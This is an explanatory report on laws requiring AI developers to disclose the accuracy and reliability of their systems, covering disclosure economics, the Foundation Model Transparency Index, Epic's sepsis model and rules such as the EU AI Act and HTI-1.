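# Requiring AI developers to disclose how good their systems are: when mandated information helps users and when it fails

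## What a quality disclosure rule is and what users cannot see for themselves

A quality disclosure rule is a law that makes sellers publish specified information about the quality of their products. Carmakers in the United States must measure fuel economy and report it to the Environmental Protection Agency, and food manufacturers must report nutritional content. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) defines quality disclosure as the systematic measurement and reporting of quality for a substantial share of the products in a market. This definition includes sellers' own reports only if someone else can verify them. For artificial intelligence, such a rule would require developers to publish how capable, accurate or reliable their systems are, so that people can choose among them and judge how far to rely on the one they have.

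In North America, software that reads veterinary X-rays can go on sale without approval from any federal agency, though the veterinarian who uses it is responsible for the result. *A systematic audit of transparency and validation disclosure* (Brundage, 2026) examined what vendors' public websites disclosed about 71 veterinary clinical AI products on the market in November 2025. It scored each product on 25 items, including error rates, the size of the training set and known failure modes. It gave no credit for phrases such as "world-class accuracy" or for a percentage with no sample size, confidence interval or study behind it. Forty-five of the 71 products scored zero. Of the 19 products that read X-rays and scans, 37% came with accuracy figures or peer-reviewed evidence. Of the 47 that write up consultations or suggest diagnoses in text, one did. Some vendors may show more during a sales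 call, but a clinic comparing products through their websites would have found very little.

The developer knows much more than the clinic, including which images it trained the software on, who labelled them, how the software did on cases held back for testing and which animals it did badly on. Only one of the 71 products came with the breed, age and sex of the animals in its data. Brundage illustrates why this matters with an algorithm that is trained mostly on adult golden retrievers and then used on an elderly Chihuahua. The clinic faces what economists call information asymmetry, where the seller knows more about a product's quality than the buyer.

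However, the developer does not know everything about how well its system works. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, also offers a model that scores patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Such models are usually measured by AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a patient who develops the condition above one who does not. A perfect model scores 1 and a coin flip 0.5. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version, based on three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled the independent tests and found 0.65. Across nine hospitals in one network, the score ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Epic could not have known from its own tests how well the model would perform at a particular hospital. A rule that only makes developers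 publish what they already know cannot supply information that both buyer and seller lack, so the rule would also have to require testing.

### Capability, accuracy, reliability and calibration

A disclosure rule should define an AI system's quality as how well the system does what its users rely on it for. Capability is the range and difficulty of the tasks it can do. Accuracy is the share of test cases it gets right. Reliability is harder to define. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows from aviation and nuclear engineering to split it into consistency from one run to the next, robustness when conditions change, predictability of failure, and limits on the damage failures cause. Predictability includes calibration. In a well-calibrated system, about 80% of the answers marked as 80% certain are right.

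Two systems can be equally accurate and still differ in other qualities that matter to users, such as consistency. For example, two AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps, using software tools) might each attempt the same ten tasks many times and succeed 80% of the time. The first always completes the same eight tasks and always fails the other two. The second fails every task one time in five, at random. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate on that task, and average over tasks. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.36. A user of the first agent can give a person the two tasks it always fails and leave the other eight unchecked, while a user of the second has to check all ten. Rabanser and colleagues also tested 15 models on two benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) and found that recent gains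 in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

Even a perfectly calibrated system may not help users decide which answers to check. If a system assigns 80% confidence to every answer and is right four times in five, it is perfectly calibrated, but its wrong answers have the same confidence score as its right ones.

### Search, experience and credence goods

The less buyers can find out for themselves, the more they need the seller's figures. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, such as clothes, which people can judge by looking before they buy, from experience goods, such as wine, which they can judge only after buying. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality buyers often cannot judge even after using them. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, point out that economists use the term in two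 senses. It can mean that customers see the result but cannot tell whether they needed what they got, as with a car repair, or that they never find out what they got, as with organic food. AI diagnosis has features of both. A dog may recover without anyone learning whether it needed the treatment the software suggested, and if the software misses a small tumour, the clinic may not find out for a long time.

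An AI system can be all three kinds of good, depending on the task. Before paying, a clinic can check whether the software accepts its image files and what it costs. Other faults show up in use. A program that takes notes during a consultation will sometimes write down something false, and the veterinarian who was in the room has a fair chance of catching it. Omissions are harder to notice, as Brundage notes, because nothing on the page shows that a detail is missing. The program is therefore an experience good for false statements and close to a credence good for omissions.

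Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022), in *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good*, tested whether people can judge an algorithm by using it. They gave 1,263 online participants an estimation task with algorithmic advice whose quality the participants could not verify. Explaining how the algorithm worked helped participants recognise its bias but made their decisions worse. Showing them the correct answer after every round made their decisions better. An online estimation task is very different from clinical work, but the result suggests that AI is often a credence good because users do not see the correct answers, and some buyers can collect those answers themselves. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared the predictions of the second version of Epic's model, running silently in three Boston-area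 hospitals, with patient outcomes in 31,951 hospital stays. A clinic with two veterinarians could not make such a comparison.

### Four rules that are not quality disclosure

Several laws on AI transparency concern something other than how good a system is. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires labels on certain AI-made content. A reader can learn from such a label where a text or picture came from, but not whether it is correct.

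A summary of a system's training data helps users judge quality only if they can predict performance from it, as the clinic with the Chihuahua might from a table of breeds. A list of scraped websites would not help the clinic, though it may matter a great deal to a copyright holder.

Reports on catastrophic risk cover matters such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon and what its developer would do about it. Their readers are mostly governments and the public, who may worry about the high capability that a customer would welcome.

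The ban on deceptive claims comes closest to a disclosure rule. The US Federal Trade Commission applied it to Workado, a company that sold software for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but independent testing on general-purpose content found 53%, according to the National Law Review. The FTC's final order forbids the company to advertise the accuracy of its detection products without competent and reliable evidence. Because the ban covers only claims that a seller chooses to make, Workado may still advertise no accuracy figure at all, an option that a disclosure rule would remove.

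### From a measurement to a better choice

A published figure leaves users better off only if several steps succeed in order. Someone must measure the right thing, and the developer must report it truthfully. Users must see the figure, understand it and act on it. Developers must then improve the product, not merely the number. Epic's sepsis models illustrate most of these steps because hospital researchers have tested them so often.

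Quality measurements can easily go wrong without any dishonesty. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers who had tested the first version of Epic's tool said that Epic's analysis was not wrong. But Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the hospital researchers thought too imprecise to be clinically useful. Tuttle and colleagues then got two very different results for the second version from the same hospital stays. Their first method uses the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who never developed it, the highest score of the whole stay. This gives an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. Their second method checks hour by hour whether sepsis follows within eight hours, which is closer to what a doctor receiving the alerts experiences. It gives an AUROC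 of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one, so a developer free to choose would presumably publish the first result.

Even the better of these figures measures prediction rather than recovery, which is what patients care about. By December 5, 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised 1,357 AI medical devices, three of which had been tested on patient outcomes, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

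Patel and colleagues found that Epic's figures for three of five models were above the range of independent results. For an index that predicts death within a year or so, Epic's own tests gave 0.89, while independent tests gave 0.76. The researchers list explanations that don't involve deceit, such as different patients or changes over time, so a rule against false figures would close only part of that gap.

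Someone also has to be able to see the figures. Epic keeps its model documentation behind an institutional login that presumably only customers can use. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) cites a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees as its source for the company's own results on the second version of its sepsis model. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using that version.

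Even professionals can have trouble understanding measures of quality. At the best of the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the second version had an AUROC of 0.92, which a hurried reader might take to mean that it is right 92% of the time. With the alarm set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, about one alarm in five was correct, because sepsis is rare. Among 10,000 patients there, roughly 180 would develop it, and the model would flag 108 of them. It would also wrongly flag 4% of the other 9,820, or about 390 people.

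Users can act on a figure by choosing another product or by using the same product differently. For example, to catch 60% of cases, one of the four health systems had to set the alarm at a score of 14 and another at 37. Individual users usually have to decide when to follow the AI system. A good figure should reduce both over-reliance (following the system when they would do better without it) and under-reliance (ignoring it when they would do better with it).

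The static effect of disclosure is that users choose better among existing products. The dynamic effect is how sellers change their products once the figures are public, and Dranove and Jin report cases in which sellers used private information to raise their ratings at consumers' expense. Dynamic effects do not require every user to read the figures. It may be enough that intermediaries such as reviewers, professional buyers, journalists and comparison services read them, because developers have reason to fear their verdicts.

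### The market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), named after bad used cars, is the classic account of what happens when buyers cannot judge quality. Suppose that three developers sell X-ray software to clinics. The good product is worth $9,000 a year to a clinic and costs $8,000 to supply, the middling one is worth $6,000 and costs $5,000, and the poor one is worth $3,000 and costs $2,000. If clinics could tell them apart, all three would sell, each at a gain of $1,000 to be split between clinic and developer. Because they cannot, a clinic will pay at most the average value, $6,000. The good developer cannot cover its costs at that price and leaves. The average value of the remaining products is $4,500, less than the middling developer's costs, so that developer leaves too, and clinics end up with the poor product at $3,000 or less. The outcome is worse in Akerlof's own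 model, where car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2 and buyers value any car at one and a half times what it is worth to its owner. At a price *p*, only cars of quality below *p* come up for sale. Their average quality is *p*/2, which is worth three quarters of *p* to buyers, so nobody buys at any price.

AI fits this model imperfectly. Most of the cost of good software comes before the first sale, so a good developer facing a low price may stay in the market but stop paying for careful testing. Brands and free trials also give buyers some information. Brundage's audit shows vendors keeping silent, the condition Akerlof's argument starts from, but it contains no evidence that the better ones are being driven out. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, had to simulate a market of AI lemons to study how users behave in one. A good seller could also escape the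 problem by proving that its product is good. Economists call the argument that nearly all sellers will do so unraveling, and lecture notes from MIT describe it and Akerlof's result as roughly inverses of each other.

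## Deciding whether developers would disclose without a mandate

If unraveling worked perfectly for AI, a disclosure mandate would be unnecessary because developers would already be publishing their figures. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently described how unraveling works in 1981. The seller of the best product gains by proving its quality, since buyers will then pay more than they would for a product of unknown quality. The products still without figures are then worse on average, so the seller of the best of these has the same reason to disclose. This continues until only the worst seller is silent, and buyers correctly infer that its product is the worst.

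Dranove and Jin list eight premises behind this result:

- Quality has a single, well-defined dimension, so everyone agrees which product is best.
- Each seller knows its own quality fully and buyers do not, so no seller can plead ignorance.
- Disclosure is free, so even a tiny rise in price makes it worthwhile.
- Sellers need not worry about how a rival will respond, either because there is only one seller or because there are very many.
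- Buyers will pay something for every improvement in quality.
- Buyers all have the same tastes.
- Buyers estimate the quality of silent products correctly.
- Buyers know how quality varies across the market, which they need for that estimate.

Sellers must also be able to prove their claims. Otherwise a poor seller could simply announce a good figure.

### Unraveling in numbers

Suppose AI systems range evenly in quality from 0 to 100, and each sells at a price equal to users' average estimate of its quality. If no developer discloses, users estimate every system at 50. Developers of systems above 50 can then get a higher price by disclosing. Once they do, the undisclosed systems range from 0 to 50, and users estimate them at 25. Developers of systems between 25 and 50 then gain by disclosing, which lowers the estimate for the rest to 12.5. The estimate keeps halving until every developer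 has a reason to disclose except the one whose system is at 0.

Now suppose that disclosing costs 10, perhaps because an auditor has to confirm the figure. A developer will disclose only if its quality minus 10 exceeds the price of a silent system. At first that price is 50, so only developers above 60 disclose. The remaining silent systems average 30, so developers above 40 disclose too. The process stops at the quality *t* where a developer earns the same either way. It earns *t* − 10 by disclosing and *t*/2, the average quality of systems between 0 and *t*, by staying silent. These are equal when *t* is 20, so developers below 20 stay silent.

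In a third case, disclosure is free again, but half of users assume that a system has average quality, 50, if its developer stays silent, whatever other developers do. The other half correctly estimate the average quality of such systems as *t*/2. The price of such a system is the average of the two estimates, 25 + *t*/4. This equals *t* when *t* is about 33, so developers whose systems have quality below 33 stay silent.

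| Round | Silent below: disclosure is free | Silent below: disclosure costs 10 | Silent below: free, but half of users take silence to mean 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| 2 | 25 | 40 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 30 | 34.4 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 25 | 33.6 |
| End | 0 | 20 | 33.3 |

Together, the two obstacles keep more developers silent than either would alone. If disclosing costs 10 and half of users are too trusting, nearly half of developers, those with quality below about 47, stay silent.

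A regulator needs to know why developers don't disclose, as well as how many don't. When the cost of disclosure is the only reason, undisclosed systems sell for 10 and are worth 10 on average, so users don't overpay. When half of users are too trusting, undisclosed systems sell for 33 and are worth about 17. A mandate would protect users in the second case, but in the first it might only add disclosure costs.

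### Developers who may not know their own quality

Users can take a developer's silence as a sign of poor performance only if they are sure the developer has a performance figure to withhold. Ronald Dye showed this in 1985 for investors who could not tell whether a company's managers had any news, but the reasoning also applies to products.

Suppose that disclosure is free and users are properly sceptical, but half of developers have never tested their systems. The untested systems have an average quality of 50. Users cannot distinguish an untested system from one whose developer is hiding a bad result, so both sell at the same price, about 41. Of every 100 developers, 50 have no result to publish and about 21 withhold a result below 41. The 71 systems without published results do average 41, so users value them correctly as a group, but they cannot tell which of them are bad.

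This obstacle is likely to matter for AI because a developer often doesn't know how well its system works for a particular customer, as with Epic's sepsis model. A developer that does know can therefore stay silent without arousing much suspicion.

### Buyers who trust silence too much

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether people draw the right conclusion from silence. In each round of a laboratory game, a sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to a receiver, who then guessed the number. The sender could not lie. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high. If everyone reasoned as Grossman and Milgrom assumed, senders would show every number above 1, and a receiver who saw nothing would guess 1. A receiver who drew no conclusion from silence would guess 3.

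Senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. The researchers also asked players what they expected others to do. Senders who expected receivers to be less sceptical of withheld numbers withheld more, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough of withheld numbers, in both their guesses and their stated beliefs.

Jin and colleagues found this excess trust among receivers who did not get repeated feedback. Receivers who learn the true number after every round can discover that silence usually means a low one, but someone who buys a credence good may never discover this. For example, a user who never finds out that a chatbot's answer was wrong has no reason to become more suspicious of developers that publish no error rate. The problem may be even worse for AI than in the game, because the game's receivers knew that the sender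 had a number to show. Many users of AI have presumably never heard of a hallucination rate (of the questions a model does not answer correctly, the share it answers wrongly instead of declining to answer), so they would not notice that a developer had left it out.

In a model by David Hirshleifer and colleagues, some buyers ignore a seller's silence and go on believing that the product is average, as half of users do in the third case above. In a model by Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty, some buyers can see that a seller has disclosed something but cannot understand it. Good and bad sellers alike may then stay silent, even though these buyers are otherwise fully rational. Many users of AI are probably in the same position as these buyers when they see a benchmark score with an unfamiliar name.

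If excess trust is the only problem, a regulator could try something less burdensome than a mandate. A column on the economics site VoxEU about the experiment advises policymakers to help customers "understand the sound of silence". For AI, a regulator might publish a list of systems with no available accuracy figure. Developers could still choose whether to disclose, but users would at least know which ones had not.

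### Several attributes and differing tastes

Unraveling can fail because good sellers do not want to compete on price, even when disclosure is free, sellers are informed and buyers are sceptical. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, model two firms whose products differ in quality and in another attribute on which tastes vary. They represent this attribute as location, with the firms at opposite ends of a street and buyers spread along it. Some buyers only want a product that is good enough, while others will always pay for more quality. All buyers place extra value on a product once they expect its quality to pass a certain level.

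For X-ray software, the distance along the street could represent how well a program works with a clinic's existing records system. When clinics are unsure how accurate two programs are, each may consider only the one that fits its system. Proof that a program is highly accurate can persuade a clinic to accept a worse fit. Both developers then compete for the same clinics, and prices and profits fall. The developer of an accurate program may therefore prefer to leave clinics uncertain. The developer of an inaccurate one has a more obvious reason to stay silent, because some clinics would buy nothing if they knew its accuracy.

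This happens only under certain combinations of tastes. Hotz and Xiao cite trade associations that fought mandates as a sign that real firms do fear disclosure. American car dealers lobbied successfully in 1976 against federal rules on inspecting used cars and disclosing the results. The National Restaurant Association opposed hygiene grade cards in Los Angeles in 1998, and a hospital association opposed mandatory reporting of serious medical errors in 2000. This lobbying is hard to explain if all but the worst sellers gain from disclosure. But the associations may have had reasons other than fear of price competition. Restaurants that disliked the cost of compliance, or that had dirty kitchens and trusting customers, would also have opposed grade cards.

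Oliver Board found a related problem when two firms compete for buyers who differ only in how much they will pay for quality. The better firm always discloses. The other may hide its quality when the two products are nearly equal, because buyers who knew how similar they were would choose the cheaper one. Developers whose models score within a point or two of each other could be in a similar position.

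More competition does not reliably produce more disclosure. In *Quality Disclosure and Competition*, Levin, Peck and Ye (2005) find that a monopolist selling two products discloses more than two rival firms selling one each. In an earlier model by Andrew Stivers, tougher competition increases disclosure. A regulator therefore cannot tell from the number of developers alone whether they would disclose without a mandate.

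### Why a mandate can do harm even where silence persists

Boyan Jovanovic, who analyzed costly disclosure in 1982, concluded that sellers disclose too much even without a mandate. In the example where disclosure costs 10, four fifths of developers disclose, so the average cost per developer across the whole market is 8. If none of them had disclosed, every system would have sold for 50, their average value. The spending only moves money from developers of poor systems to developers of good ones, and not all developers of good systems gain. A developer whose system has a quality of 55 sells it for 55 and keeps 45 after paying for disclosure, less than the 50 it would have received if no one had disclosed. But once others disclose, it has to do the same, because silence would earn it only 10.

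A mandate would make the remaining fifth of developers pay for disclosure too, raising the average cost per developer from 8 to 10. Jovanovic found that a small subsidy for selling without disclosure would do more good.

His conclusion depends on disclosure affecting only prices, but it may also lead buyers to products that suit them better. Levin and colleagues model this with two firms whose products differ in quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, and in how well they suit each buyer's taste. A firm that convinces buyers its product is 0.3 better than they thought can raise its price by 0.1 and gain five percentage points of the market. If disclosure costs more than about 0.18, neither firm ever discloses. At lower costs, firms still disclose more than is best for buyers and sellers together. However, buyers alone would benefit from more disclosure than the firms provide, so the case for a mandate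 depends partly on whether the regulator counts developers' profits as well as users' welfare.

The result also depends on timing. Levin and colleagues find that firms disclose too little if they must commit to a disclosure policy before they learn their own quality. An AI developer that promised, before training a model, to publish its scores only above a certain level would be in that situation. Firms can also disclose too little if only part of their disclosure cost is a cost to society.

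These models probably understate the value of disclosure for AI because buyers in them use the information only to decide what to buy and how much to pay. Users of AI also decide when to follow the system. A clinic that knows its software often misses small tumours can have a veterinarian check for them, even if it would have bought the same software at the same price without that information.

#### How a duty to reveal can discourage testing

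Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite raised a different objection in 1985. If the law makes sellers reveal what they know, some may choose not to find out. Suppose a developer has not tested its system and, like its users, thinks the quality could be anywhere from 0 to 100. Testing costs 5, publishing the result is free, and systems without published results sell for 50.

Without a mandate, the developer can publish a good result and hide a bad one. Half the time the result will be above 50, and these results will average 75. The rest of the time the developer stays silent and sells at 50. Its average price is therefore 62.5, which is 12.5 more than it would get without testing, so the test is worth its cost of 5. Other developers reason the same way, so users realise that a silent developer has probably seen a bad result, and this starts the unraveling.

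Now suppose that a law requires developers to publish any result they have. If developers obey it, users know that a system with no published result is untested, and they will pay 50 for it. A developer that tests must publish bad results as well as good ones, so it also gets 50 on average, minus the 5 for the test. No developer therefore tests, and users have less information than they would without the mandate.

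Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose all the findings. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell later described the trade-off for product risks in general. A mandate makes firms tell consumers more of what the firms already know, but firms learn more when they are free to hide bad news.

A law can avoid much of this problem by requiring the test as well as the result. Developers then cannot lawfully keep an untested system on the market, so they cannot avoid disclosure by not testing. They would still have a reason to avoid any further tests whose results they had to publish, so a duty to run and publish a fixed set of tests should discourage testing less than a duty to publish every internal result. Disclosure rules are also less likely to discourage tests that developers need for their own work. A company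 can hardly improve a model's coding without measuring how well it codes, but it may be able to do without a study of how often the model misleads patients.

### Which premises hold for AI

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most systematic record of what large AI developers disclose. Foundation models are general-purpose models that other AI products are built on. The third and newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. It assessed each company's flagship model as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

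The fall from 58 to 41 is a poor measure of how much developers' behaviour changed. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged. The researchers made some of the others stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point by saying its model was capable of "text generation", but now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. Four companies were new to the index, and two of them had the lowest scores.

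Companies also cooperated less in 2025, when 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024, according to Stanford CRFM's summary *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). This lowers scores because companies can report facts that outsiders could not find. Reports that the researchers had to prepare themselves scored about half as high as those the companies submitted.

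Still, some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025, and OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. Seven of the nine companies in both editions scored lower in the later one. There is little sign here of the steady move towards full disclosure that unraveling would produce.

#### Capability scores without the means to check them

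Most of the indicators say little about quality. They cover matters such as energy use, the pay of data workers and protection for whistleblowers. Four concern capabilities, and on these Wan and colleagues found a sharp divide:

| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
| --- | --- |
| Results of capability tests, when it released the model | 12 |
| The capabilities it specifically trained for | 7 |
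| The code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat the tests | 2 |
| How much of the test material was also in the training data | 0 |

Unraveling seems to have worked for the results, since only Midjourney published none. But unraveling depends on sellers being able to prove their claims, and 11 of the 13 companies did not publish enough for anyone to repeat their tests. The missing figures on training data matter because a model may score well on questions that were in that data. So a buyer comparing two high scores cannot be sure which model is better, or whether either score reflects real ability. A mandate that only required developers to publish some capability results would change very little.

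Developers are less open about results that might put buyers off. Only four of the 13 developers published risk evaluations when they released their model. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish capability results because these help to sell the model, while risk results could expose them to lawsuits. The senders in Jin, Luca and Martin's game similarly showed high numbers and hid low ones.

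#### Costs, buyers and rivals

The direct cost of disclosure is probably a minor obstacle for the largest developers, since posting a test result costs almost nothing once a company has run the test. Google has said it worries that details of computing power and model design would help competitors and people looking for security weaknesses. This may be a good reason to keep a model's design secret, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold an error rate. Cost matters more for a small company that would have to pay for a clinical study.

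Developers also only partly know how good their own models are, because customers use them for tasks the developers never tried. Six of the 13 companies had no published protocol for naming new versions and retiring old ones, so their customers may find it hard to tell whether a published score applies to the version they are using.

Businesses may demand more information than consumers do. The four companies in the index that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high, on average, as the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks and so asks for more information. That would fit the theory, since sceptical buyers give companies a reason to disclose. But four companies are a small sample, and one of them, Amazon, scored just below the overall average. The difference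 was also largest for information about data and computing, which is not what most users need to judge quality. One company declined to take part because it thought this kind of transparency inappropriate for companies that serve businesses.

The premise that quality has a single dimension clearly fails. A programmer, a student and a doctor may rank the same models differently, so a developer can publish only its good scores. Users also don't know how quality varies across the market, which can keep even good sellers from disclosing. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, who did not want to disclose long-term harm even if their own brand was less harmful than others, because the news would have reduced demand for all cigarettes. A developer with the lowest hallucination rate might likewise hesitate to advertise it, since doing so would remind customers that every model makes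 things up. A company that is ahead today may also fear having to publish a worse figure later, because the leading AI developer changes often.

If unraveling were strong, only the developers of the worst products would stay silent. The index has at least one counterexample in xAI, which shared the lowest score even though the researchers included it because it was at the technical frontier. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, an article on the results from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, and much less on incentives across the industry. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also found "systemic opacity in key areas", including testing before release. The report and the index are not fully independent, because Rishi Bommasani was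 a lead writer of the report and helps to lead the index.

#### Outside testers as an alternative

A market may not need a mandate if someone other than the seller supplies the information. Dranove and Jin note that this works when outside ratings are precise and unbiased. Anyone with an account can test a public chatbot on a set of questions and publish its error rate, whether or not the developer approves.

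Outside ratings become less trustworthy when the developer chooses which to publicise. Suppose a model's true score is 70, and two unbiased testers, working independently, are each equally likely to measure 65 or 75. A developer that publishes only the higher result will report 75 three times out of four, so its published scores will average 72.5, which is 2.5 points too high.

Outside testers also need an audience large enough to justify their costs. Testing veterinary X-ray software requires access to the product and a large set of images with confirmed diagnoses, and relatively few clinics would pay for the results. There is therefore a stronger case for requiring developers to disclose the performance of specialised products like this than the headline scores of famous chatbots.

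## What existing and proposed rules make developers publish

Lawmakers have so far demanded accuracy figures mainly from makers of specialised AI, such as software that screens job applicants or warns hospitals of sepsis, and much less from the companies behind general chatbots. Two of the adopted rules in the table plainly require measures of accuracy for users. One is the part of the EU's AI Act on high-risk systems, which does not apply yet. The other is HTI-1, an American rule on health-record software, but the government has proposed dropping the rule's accuracy requirement.

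| Rule or proposal | Who must disclose | Who receives the information | Accuracy figures? | Who checks | Latest step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Organisations that use the systems | Yes, in the instructions for use | The provider or an outside body, then national authorities | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
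| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Developers of general-purpose models | Companies building on the model; authorities on request | Test results, for authorities only | The European Commission's AI Office | Applies to new models since August 2025 |
| HTI-1 (US) | Vendors of certified health-record software | Clinicians and other users | Yes, for predictive tools | Certification bodies | Applied from January 2025; repeal proposed in December 2025 |
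| SB 53 (California) | Developers of the largest models | The public | No | The state's attorney general | In force since January 2026 |
| H.R. 8094 (US bill) | Providers of large or widely used models | The public and the FTC | Benchmark results | The FTC | Sent to a House committee in March 2026 |
| AI Systems Transparency Act (US bill) | Certain AI companies | The public | Focus on user data, safeguards and risks | The FTC | Introduced in September 2026 |
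| FTC statement on accuracy (US) | Companies that steer their systems' answers | Users | No | The FTC | Proposed in July 2026 |

### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act sets its strictest rules for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for sensitive uses listed in its third annex, such as screening job applicants, marking exams and judging creditworthiness. They also include AI in products that already need outside approval under EU law, such as many medical devices. Software that reads X-rays of animals falls into neither group, so these provisions would not help a veterinary clinic that uses it.

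Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions to the organisations that use it, which the Act calls deployers. The instructions must state the accuracy that the provider found in testing and that deployers can expect, the metrics used to measure it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, they must also state how well the system performs for particular groups of people. Article 15 repeats the duty to declare accuracy levels and metrics. It also requires the system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, but sets no numerical minimum.

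Article 13 requires more than publishing a test score, because vendors must state the accuracy that deployers can expect. Epic's first sepsis model, for instance, did much better at some hospitals than at others. The vendor of such a product would have to report more than one figure from its own tests and explain, as far as it knew, what makes the results vary.

However, the Act does not specify which metric to use. Tuttle and colleagues' two methods gave very different scores for the same sepsis model, and Article 15 does not settle which one a provider should declare. Without a common method, two providers could both comply and still publish figures that buyers cannot compare. The article requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and European standards bodies are working on technical standards for high-risk systems.

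The instructions go to deployers, so an employer would receive the accuracy figures for its screening software but a rejected applicant would not. However, the Act as adopted in 2024 also requires providers to register most Annex III systems in a public EU database and upload their instructions there. Journalists and comparison services could therefore read figures that few applicants would look up. The Act makes an exception for systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control, and medical devices and other regulated products do not go into the database.

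Most providers of systems listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act will assess their own compliance before they start selling. The outside bodies that already approve medical devices and similar products will also assess the AI in them. National authorities can investigate after a system goes on sale.

None of these duties applies yet. Those for the listed uses were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, moved them to December 2, 2027. Those for regulated products now begin on August 2, 2028. The Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards were not ready. The Act also exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly, so an employer that buys screening software in 2027 may use it for years without receiving an accuracy figure. Systems meant for public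 authorities must eventually comply even if they were already on the market.

### General-purpose models in the EU

The AI Act has separate rules for the general-purpose models that chatbots run on. A company that builds such a model into a hiring tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system and will have to declare the tool's accuracy. Article 53 is supposed to ensure that the company knows enough about the model to do this.

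Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose AI model must give documentation to companies that plan to build on the model, so they can understand its capabilities and limitations. The minimum contents, listed in Annex XII, include the tasks the model is meant for, its acceptable uses, its release date, its number of parameters, the form and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and information about its training and testing data. The annex does not mention accuracy scores, error rates or hallucination rates. A developer may need some figures to convey a model's limitations properly, but it can decide which ones.

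Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers to record their testing process and results in technical documentation, and to give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. For models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, mostly those trained with the greatest computing power, Annex XI also requires developers to describe their evaluation criteria, their metrics and how they looked for the model's limitations. The authorities must protect any trade secrets in the documentation.

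Article 53 requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used for training, but a student cannot learn from it which of two chatbots makes fewer mistakes. The rest of Article 53 helps her only if companies that read the documentation it requires pick better models for the products she uses.

Developers of free, open-source models do not have to prepare either set of documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. For other developers, the duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and will apply to older ones from August 2, 2027. The AI Office has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026.

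### Predictive tools in American hospitals

Of the rules in the table, HTI-1 came closest to showing accuracy figures to the people who rely on a system. The US Department of Health and Human Services published it in January 2024 as part of its programme for certifying health-record software. The programme is voluntary, but the large vendors take part because Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, pays hospitals less if they do not use certified software.

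From January 2025, a vendor that supplied a predictive tool with its certified software had to let users see 31 pieces of information about it in plain language. Some described the tool's purpose, the uses to avoid and the data behind it. Others concerned performance:

- how valid its predictions were in test data from the same source as the training data
- how valid they were in data from a different source
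- how fair they were in each kind of data
- any studies of whether using the tool improved patients' outcomes

The first two items address the gap between a vendor's own results and independent ones, which Epic's customers faced when its first sepsis model scored lower in independent tests than in Epic's own. A doctor who saw both kinds of result would know how far to trust the higher one. But the rule let vendors mark results from outside data as unavailable, so they did not have to run an external test. It also did not specify a measure of validity, so vendors could choose their own methods, as they can under Article 15.

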